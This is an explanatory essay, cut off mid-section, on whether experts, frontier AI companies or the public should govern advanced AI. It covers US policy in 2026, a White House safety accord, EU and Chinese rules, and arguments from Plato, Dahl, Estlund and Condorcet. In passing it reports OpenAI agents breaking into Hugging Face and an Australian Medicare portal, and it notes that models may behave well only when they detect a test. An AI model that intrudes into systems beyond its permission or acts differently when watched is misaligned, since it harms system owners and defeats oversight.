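# Public participation and expert control in the governance of advanced AI

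## Who makes the decisions about advanced AI today

The governance of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws, agreements and company rules for building the most capable AI systems, releasing them and limiting what they do. A central dispute is over who should make decisions about these systems. Some people would leave the decisions to the technical experts who build the systems and know them best. Others would give them to the public, directly or through elected representatives. Few people hold either view without qualification, so most of the argument is about which decisions each group should make and who has the last word when they disagree.

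Frontier developers are companies that build the most capable AI models, the trained programs inside products such as ChatGPT. US frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

Under technocratic control, people chosen for their technical knowledge make the decisions, and they do not answer directly to voters. A central bank that sets interest rates is the usual example. Democratic input is any way the public affects a decision, from an opinion poll to a referendum, so the term covers very different amounts of power. How much power the public has depends largely on whether the result is advisory, meaning those in power may ignore it, or binding, meaning they must carry it out.

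Deliberation is discussion in which people hear evidence and one another's reasons before they decide, whereas a poll records the opinions they already have. In a citizens' assembly, the best-known form of deliberation, organisers choose ordinary people by lot so that the group mirrors the population. The members learn about an issue, debate it and then make recommendations or decisions. Ireland held a citizens' assembly before its 2018 referendum on abortion.

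Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that others are obliged to accept. Being correct does not give someone that right. A surgeon may know which operation a patient needs and still have no right to perform it without the patient's consent.

Control by a frontier developer differs somewhat from control by experts, because executives answer to boards and investors and can overrule the company's engineers. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) summarises a New York Times report about OpenAI in the months before July 2026, when its AI agents (models that act on computers by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Employees had warned managers that the company was not monitoring its new models adequately during tests. They were told that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

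### Four decisions, each with two questions inside it

The question "Who should decide about AI?" is too broad to answer, because a person can sensibly want experts to decide whether a model is safe to release and the public to decide how fast the whole industry should move. It needs to be split into four decisions, each of which involves a technical question about what will happen and a value question about which risks are acceptable, and for whom.

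| Decision | Technical question | Value question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How fast to develop | How soon will models gain dangerous abilities, and will methods of controlling them keep up? | How much danger is worth running for earlier medicines, or for a lead over a rival country? |
| Whether to release a model | Could someone use it to make a weapon or break into computers, and will its safeguards hold? | How small must that chance be before people who gain nothing from the model should have to live with it? |
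| How a model should behave | What will it do when a user asks for something dangerous or disputed? | When should it refuse, and whose idea of harm settles that? |
| What to do after an incident | What did the model do, why, and will it do it again? | Whom must the company tell, how soon, and does the model stay in use meanwhile? |

Someone who has spent years testing models should be better placed than a randomly chosen voter to predict whether a safeguard will hold. The expert's advantage is much less obvious on questions of value. Engineers can measure how often a model helps with a cyberattack, but not how many cyberattacks people should accept in return for a better tutor. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recently contrasted his company's attitude to strict safety limits with Anthropic's, saying that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's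 benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes the remark and objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. One can agree with Altman about the trade and still accept this objection.

Who bears a risk matters as much as how large it is. Alrawi (2025), in *Regulating AI without the people*, describes an algorithm, far simpler than a frontier model, that the Dutch tax authorities used to look for childcare benefit fraud. It produced false accusations, disproportionately against families with dual nationality. The authorities ordered one single mother, Franciska Manuputty, to repay €30,000, and she ended up relying on food banks. A statistician could work out how often such a system flags innocent people, but has only one opinion among many on whether any such rate is tolerable when the errors fall hardest on one group and the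 savings go to everybody.

The two kinds of question overlap somewhat. Somebody has to choose which dangers to test for, and an evaluator who checks whether a model helps with biological weapons, but never how it affects lonely users, has already made a value judgement. The distinction is still good enough to sort most disagreements about who should decide.

### Who decides in December 2026

In the United States, AI companies make most of the decisions about advanced AI. Congress has passed no general law on frontier models. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes Congress as at an impasse, with President Donald Trump opposed to federal legislation and state legislatures stepping in on narrower matters such as chatbots and automated decision-making. The White House has its own legislative proposal, which would create no new regulator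 and would override state AI laws, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents. The proposal had not become law as of July 2026, and members of Congress have other bills pending.

Without a statute, the main rulebooks are the developers' own safety policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. These policies list abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help in making a biological weapon, and set out the tests and safeguards for them. Each company writes its own policy, decides what the test results mean, and can rewrite the policy later.

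Executives and investors set the pace of AI development, and the US government wants them to move fast. On 29 September 2026, Trump promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to Austin, some weeks earlier, after several developers had called for a slowdown, he had threatened them with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried one. Because voters elected Trump, this pressure is a form of democratic influence, but it takes the form of threats and encouragement, and no legislature has voted on a limit to the pace of development.

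The developer also decides whether to release a model. On 28 September, OpenAI itself decided to halt the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman said the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". The federal government tests models at a centre inside the Department of Commerce that opened as the AI Safety Institute and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that the testing is voluntary and secret, and that the centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. Kornbluh wants binding rules. The budget comparison is loose, since the drug regulator oversees a whole industry's products. That testing is voluntary matters more than the budget, because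 a developer can decline the test or release the model despite a bad result.

How models behave depends on documents that developers write and then train their models to follow, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. State chatbot laws place limited constraints on this behavior.

After an incident, the developer usually knows first and chooses what to do with that knowledge. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Görgen recounts that OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. For some weeks, a company in San Francisco was deciding whether Australia would know. Outsiders have more influence over this decision than over the other three. California requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. A legal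 advocacy group has brought a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has opened an inquiry into possible harms to consumers across the industry. But lawsuits and inquiries mostly come after the harm has happened.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI, not a reference to a future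 machine more intelligent than all humans. An executive order of the same day defines it exactly as existing law defines artificial intelligence.

The text fills one page, with a second for signatures, and describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into computer systems.
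- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board of directors receives the reports and makes sure that the repairs happen.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards, and the text adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later. Three of the signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are separately building an industry standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Austin reads the clause about meetings as a soft waiver of antitrust law, which normally restricts what competitors may agree among themselves. If so, the administration could withdraw the waiver from any coordination it disliked, such as an agreement to slow down.

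The Accord is advisory, although Trump called it "morally binding". It creates no new legal requirements, and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that it carries no stated consequences for a company that ignores it. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, spoke of "consequences" but did not say what they would be. Trump suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee the enterprise. Days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to manage the government's dealings with the companies, and appointed to it the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, whose agency was already investigating several of the signatories. A company might well fear offending such an administration.

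The US government has sought voluntary commitments from AI companies before. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that seven leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments in July 2023 and a second group followed that September. The Biden administration presented those commitments as an immediate step while it worked on regulation. Trump presented the Accord more as a substitute for regulation, telling reporters that the companies "have to self-police", although Zuckerberg called it "a start".

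Opinion on the Accord is divided. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though other questions about frontier AI remain open. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the Accord, or had already promised to.

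The most important detail about who decides is that the reports go to each company's own board. Görgen points out that no public authority receives them. An auditor working under the Accord can answer the technical question of whether the controls work, but none of the four layers gives anyone outside the company a right to see that answer. Nor does any layer set a limit on acceptable risk. The directors, who have shareholders to consider, make that value judgment.

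Voters had no part in setting the Accord's terms, but their unease about AI probably helped to bring it about. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, a Reuters report, reports that the meeting took place amid growing concern over AI safety and local opposition to data centres, five weeks before the midterm elections of 3 November.

### The European Union and China

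Public authorities make more of these decisions elsewhere, though the public itself may have little say. The European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in March 2024, is binding law that requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine developers that fail to comply. Alrawi argues that technical experts and industry lobbies nevertheless shaped the Act, through consultations that ordinary citizens could barely reach. This is one scholar's polemic, and it gives little weight to the elected parliament's vote on the law, but it identifies a real gap between public authority and public participation. In China, state officials who do not face competitive elections control the release and behaviour of generative AI services. Before offering the public a service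 capable of influencing opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The rules on what such a service may produce include a duty to uphold "core socialist values".

### Three claims to test

Whether the American division of authority should change depends partly on values and partly on claims about how the public and the developers would act. Evidence can support or weaken those claims, and much of the argument depends on three of them.

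1. Public deliberation would slow or burden the response to a technology that moves this fast. Records of time taken bear on this directly. The claim gains support if assemblies and consultations have held up decisions that experts alone would have made in time, and loses it if they finished within the months or years that regulators and legislatures take anyway.

2. Frontier developers would resist broad public participation. Lobbying against a binding public role would count in favour of this claim. A developer that accepted a public verdict which cost it money would count heavily against it. Statements in praise of public input are cheap and should not move anyone far.

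3. Frontier developers are not neutral judges of their own creations. The way to check is to compare their assessments with those of competent people who have no stake in the result. If the developers' errors lean towards the answer that lets them release the model, the claim stands; if they are as hard on their own systems as outsiders are, it weakens.

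## The philosophical case for rule by experts, and the case against it

Those three claims are about how people would behave, so evidence can test them. The older disagreement underneath them is about whether knowing better than other people gives anyone the right to decide for them. The view that it does is called guardianship, after the guardians who rule the ideal city in Plato's *Republic*, or epistocracy, meaning rule by those who know. In *On Democracy*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1998) called this view the major rival to democratic ideas.

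### The argument for guardianship

Plato compared a democratic city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm. None of them has learned navigation, and they call the one man who studies the stars and the winds a useless stargazer. Anyone who wants to reach port should want him to steer. Plato thought ruling was a similar skill, which a few people could master after decades of training, and that cities' troubles would not end until philosophers became kings.

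The argument has four steps:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, whatever the people making them believe.
2. A few people know much better than the rest which decisions are the good ones.
3. The stakes are high, and a bad decision harms people who had no part in it.
4. Therefore the few who know should decide, and the rest should obey.

The case for rule by experts carries over easily to AI. On this view, few people understand how frontier models work and a mistake could harm millions, so those few should decide when a model is safe to release and how fast to build the next one.

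Dahl points out that a guardian can believe that everyone's good counts equally and claim only to know better how to achieve it. John Stuart Mill, usually remembered as a defender of liberty, proposed a mild form of epistocracy in 1861, in which most adults would have a vote but educated people would have several. He feared that the least educated class, being the largest, could otherwise pass any law it liked without persuading anyone else.

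In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) argues that everyone has a right not to be ruled by the incompetent, rather than that the wise have a right to rule. He starts with three juries in criminal trials. One ignores the evidence and convicts anyway, one convicts because of a conspiracy theory, and one convicts because the defendant is a Muslim. He argues that a government that knew how these jurors reached their verdicts should not enforce them, even if the defendant is guilty and most other juries are careful.

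Brennan generalises this into a competence principle, under which it is unjust to take people's lives, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, if those deciding are incompetent or morally unreasonable, or decide incompetently. Because voters help make these decisions, he would limit the vote to citizens who can show enough competence. He concedes that this too seems unjust, because reasonable people could object to any such limit, but he thinks it is the lesser injustice.

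The competence principle is less helpful to frontier developers than it looks, because it disqualifies people from power without giving that power to anyone else. Strictly, it covers decisions backed by force, and releasing a model doesn't force anyone to do anything. But one of Brennan's reasons for the principle is that nobody should expose others to undue risk through careless decisions, which applies equally to careless votes and rushed model releases.

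Brennan says defendants are entitled to a competent jury, but this example also suggests an alternative to restricting the vote that he does not pursue. A jury consists of ordinary adults whom a court picks at random, screens for bias and requires to sit through the evidence, which makes it similar to a citizens' assembly. If such people can competently decide a murder case, then much of the incompetence that worries Brennan may arise because voters have little need to pay attention to the issues, and a test of who may vote would be the wrong remedy. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* adds that restricting the vote could not guarantee a competent decision.

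In *Democratizing AI Governance*, Ter-Minassian (2025) sets out the case for expert control of AI before recommending a mixture of expertise and participation. She argues that scientists establish what is true by testing it, that a vote does not change the result, and that public debate about AI swings between exaggerated threats and exaggerated promises. She also argues that experts can decide faster, though the strength of this argument depends on how long deliberation takes. Her example of expertise rightly overriding public opinion is the Covid-19 lockdowns, but the example is weakened by the fact that epidemiologists did not order them.

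During the COVID-19 pandemic, elected governments in most countries decided whether to impose lockdowns. Epidemiologists could estimate how many deaths a lockdown would prevent, but deciding how many months of schooling to give up for those lives was outside their expertise.

### Why expertise is not authority

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2008) accepts that some political decisions are better than others, and that some people know more about which ones are better. He also supposes, for the sake of argument, that these people would act on what they know. But he denies that their knowledge gives them authority over anyone. He objects, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

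Estlund's argument is clearest in the case of religion. Suppose that one religion is true and has consequences for how a country should be run. If those who know should rule, then its believers should rule everyone else, including people who have honestly considered the religion and doubt it. Hardly anyone accepts that. Estlund concludes that a justification for power must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. He does not fully define "qualified", but it excludes the crazy and the vicious, such as people who think their race should rule the others. Many people who are merely mistaken still qualify, and some of them will always doubt that the proposed experts are the right ones.

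He uses this requirement against Mill. Education probably helps people govern well, but educated people may also share features that make them govern worse, and these could outweigh the benefit. Correcting the group for race, class and sex would not solve this problem, because some harmful features are hard to measure and nobody has thought of others. The same objection applies to AI researchers. They know more about models than anyone else, but many own shares in the companies, and optimism about the technology may have drawn them to the field.

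This may make objecting too easy. If a reasonable suspicion is enough, one could reject almost any body of experts, including central banks. Estlund avoids the most serious form of this problem by not insisting on equal power everywhere. He is not sure he would want to reject the extra power of judges, legislators and appointed officials. He argues against the claim that superior wisdom, by itself, entitles people to more power.

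He also doesn't think that fairness alone can justify democracy. Flipping a coin would be fair, since everybody would have the same lack of influence over the result, but nobody wants to make policy that way. People want their views to count because they expect those views to be at least somewhat intelligent. A defender of public control over AI therefore has to show that the public would decide better than chance.

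### Dahl on nuclear weapons

Dahl tested guardianship on nuclear strategy, the case that suits it best because nuclear strategy is complicated, secret and capable of killing nearly everyone. He had written in 1953 that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016). His book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* appeared in 1985, and *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985) condenses it into a lecture.

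Dahl begins with the moral questions in nuclear policy, such as whether a country may threaten a war that it would be monstrous to fight, which targets it may hit, and when, if ever, surrender would be better than fighting on. Physicists and generals have no special training in such questions, and Dahl suspects that their work may weaken their moral sense.

A defender of guardianship could answer that the country should find experts who understand both morals and missiles. Dahl replies that no single science contains both kinds of knowledge. He proposes testing anyone who claims to have mastered such a science by having them state their policies in a dozen fields and having specialists in each field examine the answers.

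Experts also rely on assumptions about how the world works that are not really technical. American planners decided to put several warheads on each missile, each warhead aimed at a separate target. Critics, relying mostly on common sense, predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, arms control became harder, and the Pentagon later proposed going back to single warheads. Nuclear defence also had basic practical gaps. As late as 1982, the warning centre of the North American air defence command had no reliable emergency power supply.

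Risk makes the difficulty worse. Dahl imagines two nuclear strategies. One offers a substantial chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war comes, virtually every American dies. The other makes war harder to avoid, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population. An expert might estimate the probabilities, but expertise can't determine which strategy to prefer. Deciding how fast to develop AI is a similar problem, because it means weighing earlier medicines against a chance of catastrophe.

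Finally, the guardians might not stay good. An elected government that delegates a decision to experts can take it back, but guardians hold their power permanently, and the public's only remedy is revolution. Plato saw part of this danger and forbade his guardians to own private property or handle gold.

In a related argument described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill holds that democracy forces rulers to consider more people's interests. The best-known modern form of this argument is the economist Amartya Sen's observation that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. A ruler who does not face voters may know that people are starving but have little incentive to act quickly.

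Dahl (1989), in *Democracy and its critics*, spent two chapters on guardianship, then argued that adults should be presumed the best judges of their own interests unless there is a compelling case to the contrary. Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, objects that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of, which puts the moral case for universal suffrage in doubt. This objection counts against Dahl's claim that nobody is much better qualified to govern, but not against Estlund's argument, because he accepts from the start that people's skills are unequal.

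A more serious limit is that Dahl argued only against complete and permanent rule by experts, which almost nobody proposes for AI. He did not object to experts who advise or carry out delegated tasks. Whether his argument applies to AI therefore depends largely on whether anyone delegated the decisions and can take them back. Congress never delegated decisions about releasing frontier models to OpenAI or Google. The companies make those decisions because no law assigns them to anyone else. Companies don't need delegated authority to sell most products, but a legislature can still tighten the safety laws that apply to products such as cars.

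Democratic control remains difficult even if we reject rule by guardians. Van Buuren concludes in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* that nuclear weapons are not sufficiently compatible with democracy under any view of what nuclear strategy requires.

### Citizens choose the aims, experts the means

An obvious compromise between letting experts rule and ignoring them is to divide the work. Two American writers argued over how to do so in the 1920s. The journalist Walter Lippmann thought that citizens could not know enough about distant and complicated affairs. *Public Opinion* (1922) proposed expert bureaus to inform government officials, and *The Phantom Public* (1925) left the public little to do except support or oppose those officials when something went badly wrong.

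The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of this description of voters but rejected the remedy. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he wrote that the person who wears the shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. He argued that experts who lose contact with the public develop interests of their own and no longer know which problems need fixing. He proposed improving public discussion, though he was vague about how.

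The political philosopher Thomas Christiano developed a theory similar to Dewey's analogy that the person wearing a shoe knows best where it pinches, while the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), he argued that citizens should have an equal say in choosing society's aims, while politicians, officials and experts work out the means. For example, citizens do not need to understand monetary economics to decide how much unemployment they would accept for lower inflation.

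Citizens may find it hard to tell whether the experts are pursuing the chosen aims. Christiano addresses this problem in a chapter of *Deliberative Systems*, edited by Parkinson and Mansbridge (2012). Part of his answer is that knowledge overlaps, so a legislator may understand enough economics to question an economist, and a party activist may understand enough politics to question the legislator. Expert opinion also filters out policies that depend on theories no competent expert accepts, while leaving open the choice among the rest.

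This is the best simple account of how to share the work, but it fails when a technical choice includes a value choice. Suppose that a million people a day ask a model about biology, and a hundred of them want to make a weapon. Engineers build a filter to block the dangerous requests. At a strict setting, it stops 99 of the hundred, along with 50,000 students and researchers. At a looser setting, it stops 90, along with 5,000 harmless users. Citizens have said they want the model to be safe and useful, but that doesn't settle which setting the engineers should use. Whoever picks the setting decides whether stopping nine more dangerous requests justifies blocking 45,000 more harmless users.

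*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) traces such choices throughout AI development, from data collection to the behaviour of the finished system. When developers choose what a model should optimise, they trade accuracy, safety, fairness and cost against one another. Even a model's architecture, its basic internal design, affects how well people can explain its outputs and how much energy it uses.

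The paper would not put every technical detail to the public. It suggests that advocacy groups or regulators with enough expertise could represent the public on some of these choices. It follows that, as a modest repair to Christiano's scheme, experts should report the trade-off, in this case the two settings and their consequences, and let someone answerable to the public choose. That works for a few dozen important settings, but developers make thousands of smaller choices, and nobody could hold a public discussion about each.

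### Questions that science can pose but not answer

The technical half of the work also includes questions that experts cannot settle. In *Science and trans-science*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) called a question trans-scientific if it is one of the "questions of fact" that can be stated in scientific language but that science cannot answer. His best-known example is low-level radiation. A laboratory would need about eight billion mice to find out by direct experiment, with 95% confidence, whether a very small dose raised their mutation rate by half a percent. The probability of an extremely unlikely accident raises a similar problem, because nobody can run a thousand reactors for ten thousand years to measure how often a rare failure occurs.

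A letter in reply, also called *Science and Trans-Science*, pointed out that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. AI raises both kinds. Researchers cannot reliably tell whether a model behaves well only because it detects signs of a test, but better tools for examining its internal workings might let them. The probability that a much more capable AI would permanently escape human control is harder to estimate, because nobody can run the experiment many times and count the failures.

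Weinberg thought that a scientist's first duty in such cases was to say where the science stopped. Beyond that point the public has a stronger claim to join the argument, since the experts are no longer reporting results. An engineer who has traced how a safeguard could fail still has better reasons for an estimate than someone who has not, even if no experiment can confirm the estimate. Philosophical argument cannot establish how accurate AI experts' forecasts have been, which has to be learned by checking those forecasts against what happened.

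### What the jury theorem settles

Some defenders of democracy deny that a few experts give better answers than a large public. Aristotle thought that many ordinary people together might judge better than a few good ones, just as a feast to which many contribute can be better than a dinner that one person pays for. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem that seems to support Aristotle's view.

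Suppose that a group must choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, and their errors are independent, so that learning that one member is wrong makes it no more likely that another is. If *p* is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows (counting odd-sized groups, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. If *p* is below one half, it falls towards zero. For an odd number *n* of voters, the probability is

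P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. Take five experts who are each right 80% of the time. The chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.205. The chance for exactly four is 0.410 and for all five 0.328. Added together, these give a majority that is right about 94% of the time.

| Group | Each member is right | Errors | Majority is right |
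| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 101 citizens | 55% | independent | about 84% |
| 5 experts | 80% | independent | about 94% |
| 5 experts | 80% | identical | 80% |
| 101 citizens | 55% | identical | 55% |
| 101 citizens | 45% | independent | about 16% |

A majority of the five experts is more likely to be right than a majority of the 101 citizens, but about 250 such citizens would match the experts, and 1,001 would be right more than 99.9% of the time. If the experts trained in the same laboratories and make all the same errors, asking five of them is no better than asking one, and the 101 citizens are more likely to be right. Citizens lose the advantage of numbers in the same way if they all believe the same headline. And if a common misunderstanding leaves each citizen slightly more likely to be wrong than right, adding more citizens makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

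So the theorem supports either side, depending on the numbers one puts in, and those have to come from elsewhere. Estlund thinks nobody is entitled to assume that voters are even slightly better than chance. Prejudice or bad information can easily make them worse. There is also no neutral way to define chance, because it depends on how the options are counted. "Should the company release the model?" seems to have two answers, so a guess would be right half the time. But "yes" might mean releasing it to everyone, to vetted users only, or with its riskiest abilities removed. If these count as separate options alongside "no", there are four, and a guess would be right a quarter of the time.

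The theorem can be extended to more than two options, but the extensions are weaker with realistic numbers of voters. Estlund cites a case with three options, in which each voter has a 34% chance of choosing the best one and a 33% chance of choosing each of the others. With 1,001 voters, the best option wins only 48.9% of the time.

The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer. This assumption is much more plausible for the question of whether a safeguard will work than for the question of how much risk to accept. Even on technical questions, being more accurate does not give a group the right to rule.

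Estlund puts more hope in discussion, which Condorcet's calculation leaves out. In the old story, several blind men each touch a different part of an elephant, and none of them can tell what it is. Voting will not help them, but talking might, because each knows something the others don't. However, people can also talk one another into the same mistake, so discussion may improve each person's judgement while making the group's judgements less independent.

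In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem that readers often summarise as "diversity trumps ability". It shows that, under certain conditions, a randomly chosen group of problem-solvers outperforms a group of the individually best ones. The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in 2014 that this result follows almost immediately from the assumptions. The best solvers in the theorem are in effect copies of one another, so they all get stuck in the same places. The random group is large enough to include every type of solver, and the theorem assumes that wherever one type gets stuck, some other type can make progress. The theorem therefore gives a reason to avoid filling a safety committee with people who all think alike, but little reason to think that a random group of citizens would outperform a varied group of AI researchers.

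### Three arguments about AI

*Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, extended the criticism of guardianship to a field close to AI governance, the study of existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or permanent collapse. Cremer and Kemp argued that the field's most influential approach depended on the values of a small and unrepresentative group, who hoped for a technologically advanced future with vast numbers of people. On that view, failing to reach such a future could itself count as an existential catastrophe. They objected that this made a contested ideal part of the definition of existential risk, and that it might be used to justify drastic measures such as mass surveillance. They wanted researchers to study extinction separately from the question of which futures are good, to recruit more varied people, and to open their policy recommendations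 to democratic judgement.

The best reply is that someone with no interest in space colonies or distant descendants still has an excellent reason to oppose a technology that might kill everyone now alive. This answers the suspicion that concern about existential risk is merely a product of the field's values. It does not refute Cremer and Kemp's political point, because people who agree that extinction would be terrible can still disagree about how much liberty or prosperity to give up to make it less likely. A defender of expert control might add that future generations have the most to lose and cannot vote, but they cannot appoint experts either.

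In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), Johannes Himmelreich opposes the demand for broader and deeper public participation in decisions about AI, on five grounds. He argues that much AI does not exercise the kind of power that calls for democratic justification, and that existing institutions already govern many of its uses, so more participation would duplicate their work. He adds that participation takes time and money, which people have in unequal amounts, that participants may overlook moral problems of their own making, and that participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt the demand. Himmelreich also opposes technocratic control, and would instead make the agencies that carry out public decisions more democratic.

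His point about duplication is strong for a bank's lending software, which falls under existing law and an existing regulator. It is much weaker for frontier models in the United States, where no federal statute governs their release and federal testing is voluntary. It is also hard to argue that releasing such a model needs no public justification, since a cyberattack made with it could harm people who have never used it. The burden of participation is a better objection. Paying people who are drawn by lot removes some of the inequality, but only a few hundred people take part, and everyone else has to trust them.

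In *AGI and Democracy* (2024), Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal asked the more basic question of whether democracies should allow the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all. AGI usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person. Their question concerns upstream participation, which gives people a say in what companies build, whereas most consultation is downstream and concerns how people use the product. It also raises Plato's problem in a new form, because an AGI that governed better than any human would be a guardian with a stronger claim to knowledge than any philosopher had. Estlund's objection would apply to it unchanged.

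The strongest case against letting the public make this decision rests on freedom of research and foreign competition. Free societies do not usually ask voters before scientists pursue an idea, and a majority with a veto over research could have stopped a great deal of valuable work. If one democracy voted against AGI, a rival country might build it anyway, and the vote would only have changed who had it first. But democracies already prohibit some research aims, such as biological weapons, when the danger to other people is great enough. Foreign competition is a reason to vote for going ahead, or to seek an international agreement first, and voters can weigh it.

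## Whether public deliberation is too slow

Even people who think voters are entitled to weigh such questions may doubt that voters can do it in time. AI developers release models with new abilities every few months, but a citizens' assembly takes months to organise and a statute usually takes years. By the time the public reaches a view, the models it considered may no longer be in use. Rival companies and countries continue developing AI in the meantime, and people who dislike the likely result can delay the public process at each stage. A few experts who can decide within a week might therefore prevent harms that a more legitimate body would act on too late.

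### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call the tendency of law to fall behind technology the pacing problem. The usual explanation is that technologies build on themselves and so improve faster and faster, while legislatures work through committees, amendments and votes at about the same speed as always. In a review of the literature on AI and democratic institutions, Hakuzimana, Adekoya and Kubiak describe regulations that are out of date before they take effect. But much of what they blame is ordinary administrative weakness, such as agencies that don't share information and have too few technical staff. A government can have these problems whether or not it consults the public.

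The problem may be worse for AI than for earlier technologies, because AI can do some of the work of improving AI. Kornbluh reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates models, found that progress in Anthropic's models has roughly doubled in speed, mainly because AI is doing a growing share of the work. At that speed, a one-year deliberation misses as much progress as a two-year one used to. She also quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, who warned of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover in the next six to twelve months. "Meaningful" could mean 2% or 20%, but even 2% is a reason not to begin with a year of hearings.

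David Collingridge described a further difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

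Collingridge's dilemma is a problem for both sides, because experts who decide early are guessing too. Collingridge himself preferred decisions that people can easily correct once they discover a mistake. For AI, this makes discussion before release much more urgent when a company plans to let people download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The company cannot recall those copies, although it could withdraw a model from its own servers in an afternoon.

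### Procedure as a means of obstruction

A slow process might be worth tolerating if it made decisions fairer, but Bagley (2019), a US law professor, doubts that it reliably does. In *The Procedure Fetish*, he argues that his colleagues exaggerate how much procedural rules do to make government agencies legitimate and accountable, and that such rules can even encourage regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

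A US agency that wants to issue a rule normally has to publish a draft, invite comments, answer the significant ones and then defend the result in court. Anyone may comment, but a large company can pay lawyers to send hundreds of pages and then sue because the agency answered one point badly. If the company is better off without the rule, each month of delay is worth money to it, even if it eventually loses. In *The Procedure Fetish*, a Notice & Comment blog post about the article, Bagley says that Republican policymakers have pushed bills full of new procedural steps "knowing full well" that these would hamstring federal agencies.

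A developer that wanted to avoid limits on its models could use a citizens' assembly in the same way. It could call for one, dispute the choice of members, the briefing papers and the witnesses, and then ask for another. The length of the delay would depend on the rules. An assembly with a fixed closing date and no right of appeal adds a known number of weeks, but a right to sue over any defect in it could add years.

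Bagley wants agencies to be able to regulate, so his argument supports giving opponents fewer chances to block them, not leaving release decisions with the companies. One way to do this is through deadlines. Kornbluh recommends firm statutory deadlines for AI safety rules, with default rules that take effect automatically if an agency misses them. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984. After certain dates, companies could no longer bury untreated waste unless the Environmental Protection Agency had set standards for treating it, so the companies that produced the waste wanted the agency to finish on time.

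### When waiting is worth it

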